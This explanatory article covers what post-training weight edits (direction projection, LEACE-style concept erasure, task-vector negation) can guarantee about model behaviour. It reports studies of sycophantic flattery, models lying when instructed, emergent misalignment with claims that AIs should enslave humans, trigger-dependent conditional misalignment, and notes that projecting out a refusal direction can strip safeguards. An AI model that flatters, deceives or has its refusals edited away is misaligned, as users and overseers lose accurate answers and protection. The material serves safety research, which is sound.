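# What editing a model's weights after training can and cannot guarantee about its behaviour

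## What a weight edit is and what could be guaranteed about it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece, or token, at a time. What it has learned is stored in its weights, billions of numbers arranged in matrices. Developers normally change the weights by training the model with gradient descent, in which they show it examples, measure how wrong its predictions are, and adjust every weight to reduce the error. In a weight edit, somebody instead uses a formula to calculate a change to the matrices, adds it, and saves the result as a new model. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, write the operation as θ′ = θ + Δ, where θ stands for all the weights and Δ for the calculated change.

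Such edits take little compute, and the edited model runs as fast as the old one. A developer can also prove that an edited matrix has some property, to within the computer's numerical precision. But this proof doesn't establish what the model will do, which is what the people who want the edit care about.

### Layers, the residual stream and fine-tuning

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's initial vector (its embedding) and the output of every layer so far. Each layer has two parts, an attention block that moves information between tokens and a small network, the MLP, that works on each token separately. Both take their input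 from the stream and add a vector back into it through an output matrix. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and a layer's output stays in it unless a later layer cancels it.

Developers first pre-train a model on huge amounts of text, then use supervised fine-tuning on curated pairs of instructions and responses. Preference training usually follows, pushing the model towards responses that people or a reward model rate higher. After fine-tuning, each weight matrix equals its old value plus a change, W = W₀ + ΔW.

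That change can be very simple. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) froze the original weights W₀ and trained only a low-rank adapter, ΔW = BA, where B is a tall thin matrix and A a short wide one. The rank r is the number of columns in B. In the language model GPT-3, whose matrices can be 12,288 numbers wide, a rank of one or two was enough. A rank-2 adapter for a square matrix of that width holds 49,152 numbers, compared with about 151 million in the matrix itself. Subtracting BA from the edited weights gives back W₀ exactly.

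### Directions and projections

Most weight edits are based on the idea that a behaviour corresponds to a direction, which is a vector of length one in the space of activations (the vectors that flow through the model) or of weights. These edits can be illustrated in two dimensions, with the horizontal axis representing deference to the user and the vertical axis representing something useful, such as the model's own working on a sum. The deference direction is then d = (1, 0), and one example of an activation is h = (3, 4).

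The component of h along d is the dot product dᵀh = 3. Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. For h and d it is 3/5, or 0.6. Projecting d out of h means subtracting the component along d, h − d(dᵀh). This leaves (0, 4), which has none of the deference and all of the working.

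If a behaviour depends on several directions, they span a subspace. When the columns of a matrix V are mutually perpendicular unit vectors that span this subspace, the projection P = I − VVᵀ removes the part of a vector that lies in the subspace and keeps the rest.

The editor has to estimate d, usually by taking a difference of means: run the model on examples with the behaviour and examples without it, average the activations in each group, and subtract. When there are many candidate vectors, singular value decomposition (SVD) can reduce them to a few. It writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices ordered by size, and the first of these give the matrix's main directions. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) used both methods in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. They computed difference-of-means vectors from nine datasets, stacked them, took the leading direction for each behaviour,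 and compared behaviours by cosine similarity. In early layers, agreeing with a user who is wrong and agreeing with a user who is right had almost the same direction (cosine about 0.99), but by layer 25 the cosine was about 0.07.

Three families of edit build on this geometry:

- Projecting out a direction multiplies the model's output matrices by P, so that they can no longer write into the chosen subspace.
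- Subtracting a weight change takes the difference between weights after and before fine-tuning, the task vector, and removes some or all of it.
- Filtering an update takes a change that somebody wants to make and strips out whatever would disturb chosen outputs, leaving a change whose null space (the input directions on which it has no effect) contains the inputs to protect.

Directions in activations and changes in weights are related but only loosely interchangeable. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compared a small nudge to an MLP's input with a small change to its weights. When both are tiny, their effects have the same form to first order, apart from one extra term that comes from the output matrix. The paper also shows that adjusting the MLP's output matrix and adjusting the stream after the MLP can express different functions, so we can't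 automatically infer from a direction found in activations which weight change produced it.

### Four kinds of claim

When someone reports that an edit "removes" a behaviour, the sentence can mean at least four things.

1. An algebraic claim concerns a matrix or an activation. Example: dᵀW′ = 0, so the edited matrix W′ writes nothing along d. Arithmetic settles it, with no prompts at all.
2. An average claim concerns behaviour over a distribution of inputs, such as "on medical questions of this sort, the model gives in to a mistaken user less than 2% of the time". Testers estimate it from a sample.
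3. A worst-case claim covers every input in a region. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, state removal as g(x) ≤ 0 for all x in R, where g is an output that is positive when the skill is present. A certificate is a proof that no x in R breaks the inequality.
4. A lasting claim concerns the model after further updates. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, fix a set of forbidden input–output pairs and a dataset, and require that the model still produces none of those pairs after one gradient step of any size on that dataset.

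Some of these claims imply others. A worst-case claim over a region also bounds the average for any distribution inside that region. The definition from Bakman and colleagues allows a step of size zero, so a model that meets it must also be free of the unwanted behaviour before any step is taken. The reverse implications do not hold, and an algebraic claim alone implies none of the others.

An intermediate guarantee would bound how far the edit moves the model's outputs. BlockCert, an earlier system that Uddin and colleagues discuss, certifies such bounds over a finite set of prompts. They seem right to object that outputs can change a lot while the unwanted skill survives, and that a small change can still break something useful.

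### One model, four claims

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an assistant on curated conversations and it becomes sycophantic, affirming and flattering users even when they are wrong. This does happen, but whether a model has become more sycophantic can depend on the measure. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy benchmarks on the public checkpoints of three open models. SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights, sided with the user's stated opinion 71.4% of the time before supervised fine-tuning and 91.8% after it, and preference training left that rate unchanged. But on a benchmark that measures how often a model drops a correct answer under pushback, the same fine-tuning step lowered the rate from 65.9% to 53.4%.

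Yang and colleagues also found, in all three models, a direction that raises sycophancy when added and lowers it when subtracted. Our developer computes a similar direction, d, and projects it out of every matrix that writes to the residual stream, using W′ = W − ddᵀW. The algebraic claim now holds for every possible prompt. Because the stream is the sum of what those matrices write, it has no component along d at any layer, provided the developer also treats the embedding and any constant bias terms.

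The average claim can still fail, because what reaches the output has passed through many later layers, and these are not linear. The technical note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that adding a vector to the stream also changes every later layer's contribution, through the MLP's non-linearity, the normalisation steps and attention to other tokens, and that no simple formula gives the total effect. The same holds for removing a vector. Such interventions often work, but the note argues that the evidence has to come from experiments, because the architecture does not guarantee that they will.

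If the examples used to derive d all showed agreement with false claims, the edit may not reduce flattery. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the direction for gushing praise is nearly perpendicular to both kinds of agreement (cosine below 0.2), and that steering one behaviour left the others almost unchanged. The edit may also harm behaviour the developer wants to keep. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) zeroed a tiny fraction of the weights, chosen because they supported sycophancy. Sycophancy fell and scores on standard benchmarks largely held up, but the models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources, which a developer who checked only sycophancy and general ability would have missed.

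Suppose an edited model gives in to mistaken users in none of 1,000 sampled conversations. We can then be 95% confident that the true rate, on conversations drawn the same way, is below about 0.3%. We still don't know which conversations would produce the remaining failures, and the bound doesn't apply to other kinds of conversation, where failures can be much more common. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions. When the remark "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" was changed to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned. The study tested changes to training as remedies, not weight edits, so it doesn't show that edits fail in this way. It does show that a model can give no misaligned answers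 on ordinary tests and still give them on inputs that resemble its original training data, so the developer of a sycophantic model should check such inputs.

A worst-case claim would close that gap if it could be stated. Uddin and colleagues obtain such claims for small networks and for skills with an exact specification, but they warn that real harms may not have one. Sycophancy, for example, is hard to specify. Shapira and colleagues argue that whether a model should have changed its answer depends on the evidence it was given, not on whether the new answer is correct. Expressing that criterion as an inequality over a region of inputs is itself a research problem.

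Finally, somebody fine-tunes the edited model for a new purpose. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested this on five models from which they had projected out a different behaviour, refusal of harmful requests. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, only 0.4% of the weight edit had been undone on average, so the algebraic claim still held almost exactly, but the average refusal rate had gone back up from 0.06 to 0.61.

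### Proxy error

Much of this arises because the developer wanted to delete whatever carries sycophancy but instead deleted d, a vector computed from examples, which we call the estimated direction. Proxy error is any difference between the estimated direction or subspace and the true one.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the estimated direction is (0.8, 0.6) instead of the true (1, 0), a cosine similarity of 0.8. Projecting the estimate out of h = (3, 4) gives (−0.84, 1.12), which has a component of exactly zero along the estimated direction, as projection guarantees. But the component along the true direction is −0.84 rather than zero, so the edit overshot, and the useful component has dropped from 4 to 1.12. An activation that was all deference, (3, 0), would become (1.08, −1.44). Over a third of the deference would remain, and the useful component, which had been zero, would now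 contain interference of −1.44.

Proxy error takes three forms. Noise arises because the examples are finite, so another sample would have given a slightly different vector. Omission means the estimate covers only part of what carries the behaviour, as when an edit affects false agreement but not flattery. Mixing means the estimate also includes something else that happened to differ between the two groups of examples, such as length or politeness. Careful experimenters design their examples to avoid mixing. The contrasting examples used by Yang and colleagues, for instance, differ only in the last token, which is the letter of the chosen answer.

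Entanglement is a separate problem, in which the model uses overlapping mechanisms for unwanted and useful behaviour. Better estimation does not solve it, because even an edit based on a perfect estimate would damage useful behaviour. The pruning result from Shapira and colleagues looks like an example, and *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) raises the same concern.

The discussion of error so far assumes that a true direction exists. For some behaviours in some models, there may be none that an editor can use. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports no usable direction for giving in to pushback. It also cites earlier work in which sycophancy was easy to detect in the residual stream, but steering along the directions found there did not change behaviour. In that work, steering was effective only in a few attention heads in the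 middle layers.

### Emergent misalignment as a test case

Sycophancy is awkward to study in experiments on edits because it is partly present before fine-tuning, it comes in several kinds, and people disagree about when agreement is excessive. Many experiments therefore use a behaviour that researchers can induce, such as emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes and never mentioned them. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code, including claims that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. With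 the later GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%.

When the weights are open, researchers can compare the clean model with the damaged one and inspect the weight change responsible. That change also seems to be simple. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Soligo and colleagues found in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different narrow datasets converge on nearly the same direction in the residual stream. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an especially small edit, in which nine rank-1 adapters were enough to misalign a 14-billion-weight Qwen model. Adding the resulting direction to the untouched chat model made up to 50% of its answers misaligned, and deleting it from the misaligned model removed the misalignment on the questions tested.

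## Projecting a direction out of the weights

The edit that the developer of the sycophantic assistant used needs one multiplication per matrix, and the proof that it works takes one line.

### The edit and its proof

Let W be a matrix whose output Wx a layer adds to the residual stream, and let u be a direction in the stream, with length one. The component of the output along u is the number uᵀWx. To delete it from every output, the developer replaces W with

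W′ = W − u(uᵀW) = (I − uuᵀ)W.

Since u has length one, uᵀu = 1, and therefore

uᵀW′x = uᵀWx − (uᵀu)(uᵀWx) = 0.

Nothing here depends on x, so the result holds even for inputs that no text could produce.

For example, if u = (0.6, 0.8) and the output is (2, 1), the component along u is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2u = (1.2, 1.6) leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose component along u is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

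Projecting u out of W is the smallest edit that stops W from writing along u. Any change Δ that does this must satisfy uᵀΔ = −uᵀW, and Δ = −u(uᵀW) does so without changing the rest of any output. This change has rank one, so a developer can store it as one column and one row, like a rank-1 LoRA adapter, and use it to undo the edit later. Nobody can undo the edit from the edited matrix alone, because that matrix no longer contains the row uᵀW.

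To delete several directions at once, the developer uses I − VVᵀ instead of I − uuᵀ. ProFS, an edit that Si and colleagues describe, deletes directions for toxic text this way, and other edits do the same with directions tied to a model's persona.

### Projecting at run time

Researchers often test a direction by projecting it out of the stream while the model runs, which leaves the weights unchanged. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (2026), a study of how eight models give in to pushback, does this in each layer at the input, between the attention block and the MLP, and at the output. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) describes run-time projection as mathematically identical to editing every matrix that writes to the stream.

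To see why, let P = I − uuᵀ and suppose that a block receives the same stream s, with no component along u, in both versions of the model. The block then computes the same internal activations a in both. The run-time version adds Wa to s and projects the sum, which gives P(s + Wa) = s + PWa because Ps = s. The edited version adds PWa to s, which gives the same result. The two streams therefore stay equal through every layer if they are equal at the start.

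That last condition is why the embeddings need the edit too. If the developer does not edit them, the component uᵀe of a token's embedding e along u remains until the last layer, because no edited matrix can write along u to cancel it.

Biases cause a similar leak. If a block adds a constant vector b after its matrix, the edited block writes PWa + b, which has the component uᵀb along u on every token. *WAQS* (Zhu and Khalili, 2026) gives the general rule that building a linear run-time change M into a layer means replacing both W with MW and b with Mb. Leaving even one matrix unedited also breaks the equivalence between the weight edit and the run-time change. A mixture-of-experts model has many small MLPs and sends each token through a few of them, so all of those MLPs need the edit.

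Some architectures, such as Gemma 2, need more care because they normalise a block's output before adding it to the stream, and the normalisation multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale. With scales of 1 and 2, the clean output (0.8, −0.6) becomes (0.8, −1.2), and its component along u is −0.48 instead of zero. Zhu and Khalili can build a run-time change into such a layer only if the change treats each coordinate separately, but a projection usually mixes coordinates.

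If the developer edits only some of the matrices, the result differs from projecting u out of the stream at run time. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) points out that projecting a direction out of one attention head's output matrix subtracts exactly one term from the stream. Whatever other components wrote along u remains, whereas a run-time projection after that layer would remove it too. Adila and colleagues attribute the difference to the skip connection, which carries the stream past a block unchanged and is unaffected by edits to the block's weights. In a Llama model they measured, MLP outputs made up only 40–70% of the size of the stream leaving each layer, so an edit confined to MLP matrices can miss much of the stream.

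Some run-time interventions have no exact counterpart in the weights. A linear layer can absorb a change only if the change is affine, meaning a fixed matrix multiplication plus a constant. Zhu and Khalili consider steering that pushes an activation along the gradient of a score f(x), and prove that the push is affine only when f is a polynomial of degree two or less. Projection is affine, since it is the case f(x) = −½(uᵀx)² with a step of one, but a rule like "project only if the user is wrong" is not.

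### Erasing a concept from linear readers

Deleting the component along u may leave other components that still reveal the concept. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) worked out in *LEACE* exactly when a linear classifier can no longer detect it.

Let X be an activation and Z a label, such as "sycophantic" or "not sycophantic". A linear reader predicts Z by multiplying X by some weights and adding a constant. The activations are linearly guarded if, for every convex loss (such as the one logistic regression uses), no linear reader has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. The theorem is that this holds if and only if every class has the same mean activation, or equivalently, if X has zero covariance with Z.

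Equal means are enough because a linear score, averaged over a class, is the score of the class's average activation. Under a convex loss, replacing scattered scores with their average never increases the loss. A linear reader therefore does no better than it would with only the class averages, and if those are equal, they can't distinguish the classes. Conversely, if the best linear reader doesn't use X, the slope of the loss with respect to the reader's weights is zero at that point, and for logistic regression this forces the means to be equal.

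With two classes, an eraser therefore has to delete the difference between their means, δ. The ordinary projection with u = δ/|δ| does this, so an edit that uses a difference of means satisfies the theorem on the examples used to compute those means. But this projection usually changes the activations more than necessary.

The condition fixes what the eraser must delete but leaves open where the points end up. Whatever the eraser subtracts from X must have the same covariance with Z as X itself does. The smallest quantity with a given covariance is a multiple of the best linear guess at Z, so LEACE computes that guess from all the coordinates together and moves each point along δ in proportion to it. When the covariance matrix Σ of the activations is invertible and μ is their mean, the eraser for two classes is

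r(x) = x − δ · δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

Because the argument applies to each coordinate separately, LEACE minimises the mean squared change under every norm that comes from an inner product, not just Euclidean distance.

Suppose two features have mean zero, variances of 2 and 1, and a covariance of 1, and only the first differs in mean between the classes. The ordinary projection maps (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂), with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE maps it to (x₂, x₂), with a mean squared change of 1. Both satisfy the theorem, but LEACE replaces the first feature with its linear prediction from the second instead of setting it to zero.

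Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the representations of short biographies in BERT, an older language model. A classifier then used the edited representations to predict each person's profession. Its accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between men and women in how often it recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers refitted the classifier on the edited representations, the gap went back up to 0.158.

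When LEACE is applied to a whole model, each edit changes the activations that later layers receive, so fitting all the erasers on the original model and switching them on together may leave some of the concept behind. Belrose and colleagues instead fit the first layer's eraser, run the edited activations forward, fit the next, and so on. They used this method to erase part-of-speech information from the input to every block of LLaMA-7B. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, whereas erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. A cruder eraser that ignores correlations between features raised the loss to 3.24, so some of the damage from an edit comes from how it removes the concept rather than from the loss of the concept itself.

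The theorem has limits even for linear readers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the means come from a sample, so the guarantee covers that sample but not necessarily new data. The paper also proves that equal means overall can conflict with equal means inside subgroups. Suppose the sycophantic examples are more often about medicine than the others are, but within each topic both kinds of answer have the same mean, m₁ for medicine and m₀ for everything else. If medicine makes up a share π₁ of the sycophantic examples and π₀ of the others, the overall means differ by (π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀). Since the shares differ, the overall means can match only if m₁ = m₀, which erases the topic for linear readers as well. An eraser that equalises the overall means and keeps the topic must therefore leave sycophancy readable within at least one topic. The paper reports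 this kind of leak after LEACE in all four image models tested on photographs of faces. It may also explain why the gap in the biography experiment came back.

### What a nonlinear reader still finds

Suppose an activation is a single number that is 1 or −1 for class A and 3 or −3 for class B, with all four values equally likely. Both class means are zero, so LEACE changes nothing. But a classifier that squares the number separates the classes perfectly, because it gets 1 for every A and 9 for every B. Even a linear rule that answers "B" only above 2 is right 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The theorem still holds because it covers only convex losses, and counting mistakes is not one. The claim that "no linear classifier can recover the concept" therefore needs that qualification. Logistic regression, which has a convex loss, would give the number zero weight if trained on these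 data.

A transformer's MLPs are nonlinear, so they could use a difference in spread. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, show that real activations contain such differences. They took activations from the middle layer of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights, erased a concept, and trained a new small neural network, or probe, to recover it. The table gives the probe's average accuracy in per cent. The first column gives the accuracy of always guessing the more common class, which is the level the probe's accuracy should fall to if erasure is complete.

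| Concept | Commoner class | After LEACE | After LEACE and covariance step | After MANCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0 | 69.3 | 56.3 | 56.0 |
| Gender | 53.9 | 74.3 | 68.7 | 53.9 |
| Safety | 51.0 | 73.2 | 62.5 | 51.2 |

The covariance step deletes the two directions in which the classes differ most in spread. For sycophancy, those directions held nearly everything LEACE had missed. In Mistral-7B, the probe still recovered sycophancy 92.0% of the time after LEACE, but only 55.1% of the time after the covariance step, which is the rate for guessing. LEACE left more complicated traces of gender and safety.

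MANCE is a trial-and-error method for removing these traces. It trains a nonlinear probe and computes, for each activation, the change that would most alter the probe's prediction. To protect other information, it keeps only the part of that change along directions in which similar natural activations vary. It then moves the activation a small step and repeats the process for 60 rounds, with a new probe every eight. MANCE++ runs LEACE and the covariance step first. For the results in the table, it was allowed to reduce accuracy by up to five percentage points on a task that the researchers wanted to preserve, such as predicting profession when gender is the target. When the limit was one point, it stayed within the limit in only 33 of 39 combinations of model and concept.

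Avitan and colleagues note that they used one kind of probe for these measurements, and a different probe might find more. MANCE also computes a separate step for each activation, so it is not an affine map, and a developer can't write it into a weight matrix as they could with LEACE.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) offers a theorem for nonlinear readers. Its method trains one network to compress an activation into a code, and a second to rebuild the activation from the code and the concept's value. If the rebuilding is perfect and the code is statistically independent of the concept, the code holds everything in the activation except the concept. The proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the activation, and training may not achieve perfect rebuilding or an independent code. The method still performed well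 on biographies encoded by BERT. With gender recovery at about 56%, it kept about 74% accuracy on profession, compared with 61% for the best earlier method.

A guarantee against all nonlinear readers may be impossible. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that it would require either destroying other information or knowing in detail how the data arose, because an activation could in principle hold a concept in encrypted form. Equalising the classes' spread as well as their means can also backfire. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) describes a quadratic version of LEACE that does this by applying a different transformation to each class. The shape of the transformed data can then reveal the class.

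### Why the behaviour can survive

Most weight edits aim for a lower standard than nonlinear erasure. People who make them usually hope that the model itself relies on u, regardless of what a nonlinear probe could recover, but the algebra can't show whether the model does.

After a complete edit, no layer can write along u. But later layers still have access to the text from which an earlier layer computed, for example, that the user wants agreement, so they can compute this again and write it along another direction. The original model may also have used several directions to represent it. A run-time projection at one layer does not stop later layers from writing along u again.

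*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a test that rules out this last possibility. The researchers estimated a direction at layer 40 of an 80-layer model for a behaviour they call derailing, and projected it out at all 80 layers. They estimated the direction on half of their 100 items and tested on the other half, then swapped the halves. Derailing fell from 21 of 50 answers to 9 in one test and from 23 of 50 to 5 in the other. The direction contributed to derailing, but the behaviour still appeared in 14 of 100 answers when the direction's component was zero in every layer, so something else must also have supported it.

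Their control, projecting out a random direction, is worth copying. It changed the wording of 86 of 100 answers, so a change in wording is not evidence that an edit has hit its target. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* includes a similar check, in which the researchers also delete a direction that had failed their validation tests. They count only questions that the model initially answers correctly both with and without the projection, because the projection can change the first answer as well as the response to pushback.

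Some changes in behaviour come from normalisation. In the worked example, the projection shrinks the output from a length of about 2.24 to 1. If that vector were the whole stream, the next layer's normalisation would scale it back up, making the remaining component more than twice as large as it would have been without the edit. In a real model, u usually accounts for a small part of the stream, so the effect is weaker.

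Projecting a direction out of the weights can also stop a model from refusing harmful requests, so people who have the weights can use this edit to weaken safeguards as well as strengthen them.

### Two tests of behaviour

Si and colleagues compared training-free methods on four models with 7 to 70 billion weights, measuring safety, truthfulness, bias, general ability and resistance to attack. They excluded weight editing because, they said, it has mainly targeted toxic text. The closest evidence therefore comes from two run-time methods. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) adds a difference-of-means vector to the residual stream. Spectral Editing of Activations (SEA) uses projections to keep what activations share with good examples and suppress what they share with bad ones.

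Neither was dependable. On Llama-2-7B, the truthfulness version of SEA raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 31.5% to 33.4%, while the quality of open-ended answers dropped slightly, from 7.0 to 6.6 out of 10. On Llama-3.1-70B, it left TruthfulQA accuracy almost unchanged (41.1% before, 40.9% after) and lowered the score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge by only two points, but open-ended answers fell from 9.0 to 1.0, the lowest possible mark. When a CAA vector for sycophancy was applied to Mistral-7B, the model's general-knowledge score stayed at 55.6%, but its open-ended answers fell from 8.2 to 1.7. Multiple-choice tests alone would have missed the severe damage to these last two models.

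No method in the comparison improved safety, truthfulness and bias all at once, and neither did any of the eight combinations that Si and colleagues tried. Settings that worked on one model often failed on another.

*Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests an edit that does change the weights, but by scaling some of them rather than by projection. The edit aims to stop models from lying when instructed to. The researchers write paired prompts that ask for false and for truthful answers, in the basic version to the same 25 general-knowledge questions, and record how active each input channel of each matrix is under both. A weight scores highly if it is large and its channel is much more active under the instruction to answer falsely. In every attention and MLP matrix, the edit multiplies the top-scoring 4%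 of weights by a common factor, which can shrink them, set them to zero or reverse their sign. The factor is chosen using validation data. The mathematics motivates the choice of weights, but the method has no counterpart to uᵀW′x = 0, and the evidence that it works is experimental.

The experiment tested five models of 3 to 8 billion weights on two benchmarks, Liars' Bench and AI Liar. Each question was first put to the unedited model without any instruction to deceive, and was dropped if the model answered wrongly. The honest response rate is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gives the same answer when instructed to deceive.

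| Method | Liars' Bench (%) | AI Liar (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 63.0 | 54.5 |
| System prompt asking for honesty | 77.4 | 53.8 |
| Steering at one layer (CAA) | 78.7 | 74.8 |
| Weight edit | 84.9 | 79.4 |

The weight edit had the highest honesty rate for every model on both benchmarks, but its lead over the best alternative was statistically significant for only three of the five models. On Liars' Bench, its honesty rate ranged from 72.5% for OLMo-2-7B to 94.4% for Qwen2.5-3B. After the edit, the models still lied, on average, on about one question in seven on one benchmark and one in five on the other.

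A second experiment tested whether the edit carries over to prompts unlike those used to build it. The researchers put 1,302 facts into seven prompt formats, which differed in where the instruction to lie appeared, how the model had to answer and whether the conversation had several turns. They built each edit from 200 paired prompts in one format and tested it on all seven, with different facts and wordings. Across four models, the honest response rate in new single-turn formats averaged 95.8% with the edit, 83.4% with steering and 65.3% with no intervention. In the worst combination of building and testing formats, the rate averaged 87.9% with the edit and 54.8% with steering. This is strong evidence that the edit transfers to new formats, but it doesn't show that weights are a better place to intervene than activations, because the steering acted on one layer and the edit on all of them.

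In multi-turn conversations, the edit's effect depended on the model. The share of honest responses rose from 21.4% to 90.3% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 60.7% to 86.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, but fell from 68.0% to 66.2% on Phi-4-mini and from 58.4% to 51.3% on Falcon3-3B.

The edit also seems to act on something other than lying itself. It had no effect on lies that a model tells because it has an incentive to. On four models, it cut compliance with legitimate requests for false statements by 8 to 29 percentage points, mostly because the models corrected the facts instead. A separate edit, built from prompts about sexism that did not mention lying, made Llama-3.1-8B more honest when instructed to lie. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues conclude that part of what their method removes is a shared mechanism for following such instructions.

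## Subtracting the weight change that carries a behaviour

A developer who has no good direction to project out can instead train the unwanted behaviour into a copy of the model, record how the copy's weights change, and subtract that change from the original model's weights.

### Task vectors and negation

Let θ₀ be the copy's weights before this training and θ_ft its weights afterwards. The task vector is τ = θ_ft − θ₀, and negation replaces the weights θ of the model under repair with

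θ′ = θ − λτ,

where the number λ sets the strength of the edit.

If a single fine-tuning run introduced the behaviour and did nothing else, subtracting its weight change with λ = 1 would undo that run. But the run that made our developer's assistant sycophantic also trained it to follow instructions, so subtracting the whole change would remove both. The developer therefore fine-tunes a separate copy on sycophantic answers alone and subtracts that copy's τ from the assistant. No training run has produced the resulting weights, so we can't work out from the algebra how they will behave.

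*Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a 2023 paper in which Ilharco and colleagues introduced task vectors. They found that subtracting a task vector sharply lowered an image classifier's accuracy on the target task and had little effect on control tasks. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, repeated the experiment on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In the largest version they tested, subtraction cut average accuracy on eight target tasks from 64.5% to 18.1%. Accuracy on ImageNet, a broad image test used as the control, fell only from 77.4% to 74.4%.

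An alternative is gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the unwanted examples. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vector Bases*, tested both methods on the same version of CLIP. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the target tasks to 3.9%, but it also reduced ImageNet accuracy to 16.3%, while negation left ImageNet accuracy at 72.9%. This is probably because the fine-tuning that produces τ settles as its loss nears a minimum, whereas gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) proves that the task-vector method converges and takes this as a sign that it is less prone to removing too much. It also warns that the damage still builds up over repeated removals.

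### Why subtraction could spare other behaviour

Let f(x; θ) be some output of the model on input x, such as the score it gives to one answer. When λτ is small, a first-order expansion gives

f(x; θ − λτ) ≈ f(x; θ) − λ τᵀ∇f(x; θ),

where the gradient ∇f lists how sensitive the output is to each weight. The output on x therefore stays put if τ is perpendicular to the gradient at x.

In a model with two weights, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient with respect to the weights is the input. Fine-tuning on an unwanted task whose only input is (1, 0) therefore changes only w₁, so the weight change τ might be (2, 0). Subtracting τ lowers the output on (1, 0) by 2 and does not change the output on (0, 1). But if a wanted task uses the input (0.6, 0.8), the output on that input drops by 1.2.

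The expansion also suggests why performance on the target task should suffer. According to *Model Merging* (2026), the task vector from a short fine-tuning run is approximately a negative gradient of the loss, τ ≈ −η∇L for some step size η. Subtracting λτ therefore moves the weights in the direction that increases the target loss, which rises by about λη|∇L|².

Adding and subtracting task vectors depends on a condition that Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard named weight disentanglement in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023). Suppose each of several tasks has its own set of inputs and its own task vector, and any combination of these vectors can be added to θ₀, with positive or negative coefficients. The model is disentangled if its output on a task's inputs depends only on the coefficient of that task's vector, and its output on inputs outside all the tasks stays the same. Subtracting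 one task vector from a disentangled model therefore leaves its output on every other task's inputs unchanged. The definition doesn't require the model to get worse at the subtracted task, so showing that it forgets the task takes a separate argument or a test.

Ortiz-Jimenez and his co-authors found that the first-order approximation can't fully account for how well task arithmetic works in ordinary, nonlinear models. They also found that fine-tuning a linearised copy of the model, for which the approximation is exact, strengthens disentanglement. *Model Merging* reports that this improves negation by up to 13 percentage points, but notes that the method changes the fine-tuning procedure and so can't help with checkpoints that have already been fine-tuned.

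To explain when disentanglement holds, Liu and colleagues treat each column of a weight matrix as a feature and suppose that two tasks rely on separate sets of columns. Training on the second task then changes only the second set, because the loss is insensitive to the other columns. Outputs on the first task are insensitive to the second set, so every term in τᵀ∇f has a zero factor and, to first order, the tasks don't interfere. The proof fails when the tasks share a feature, because both factors in that feature's terms are then usually non-zero. Liu and colleagues concede that tasks often share features.

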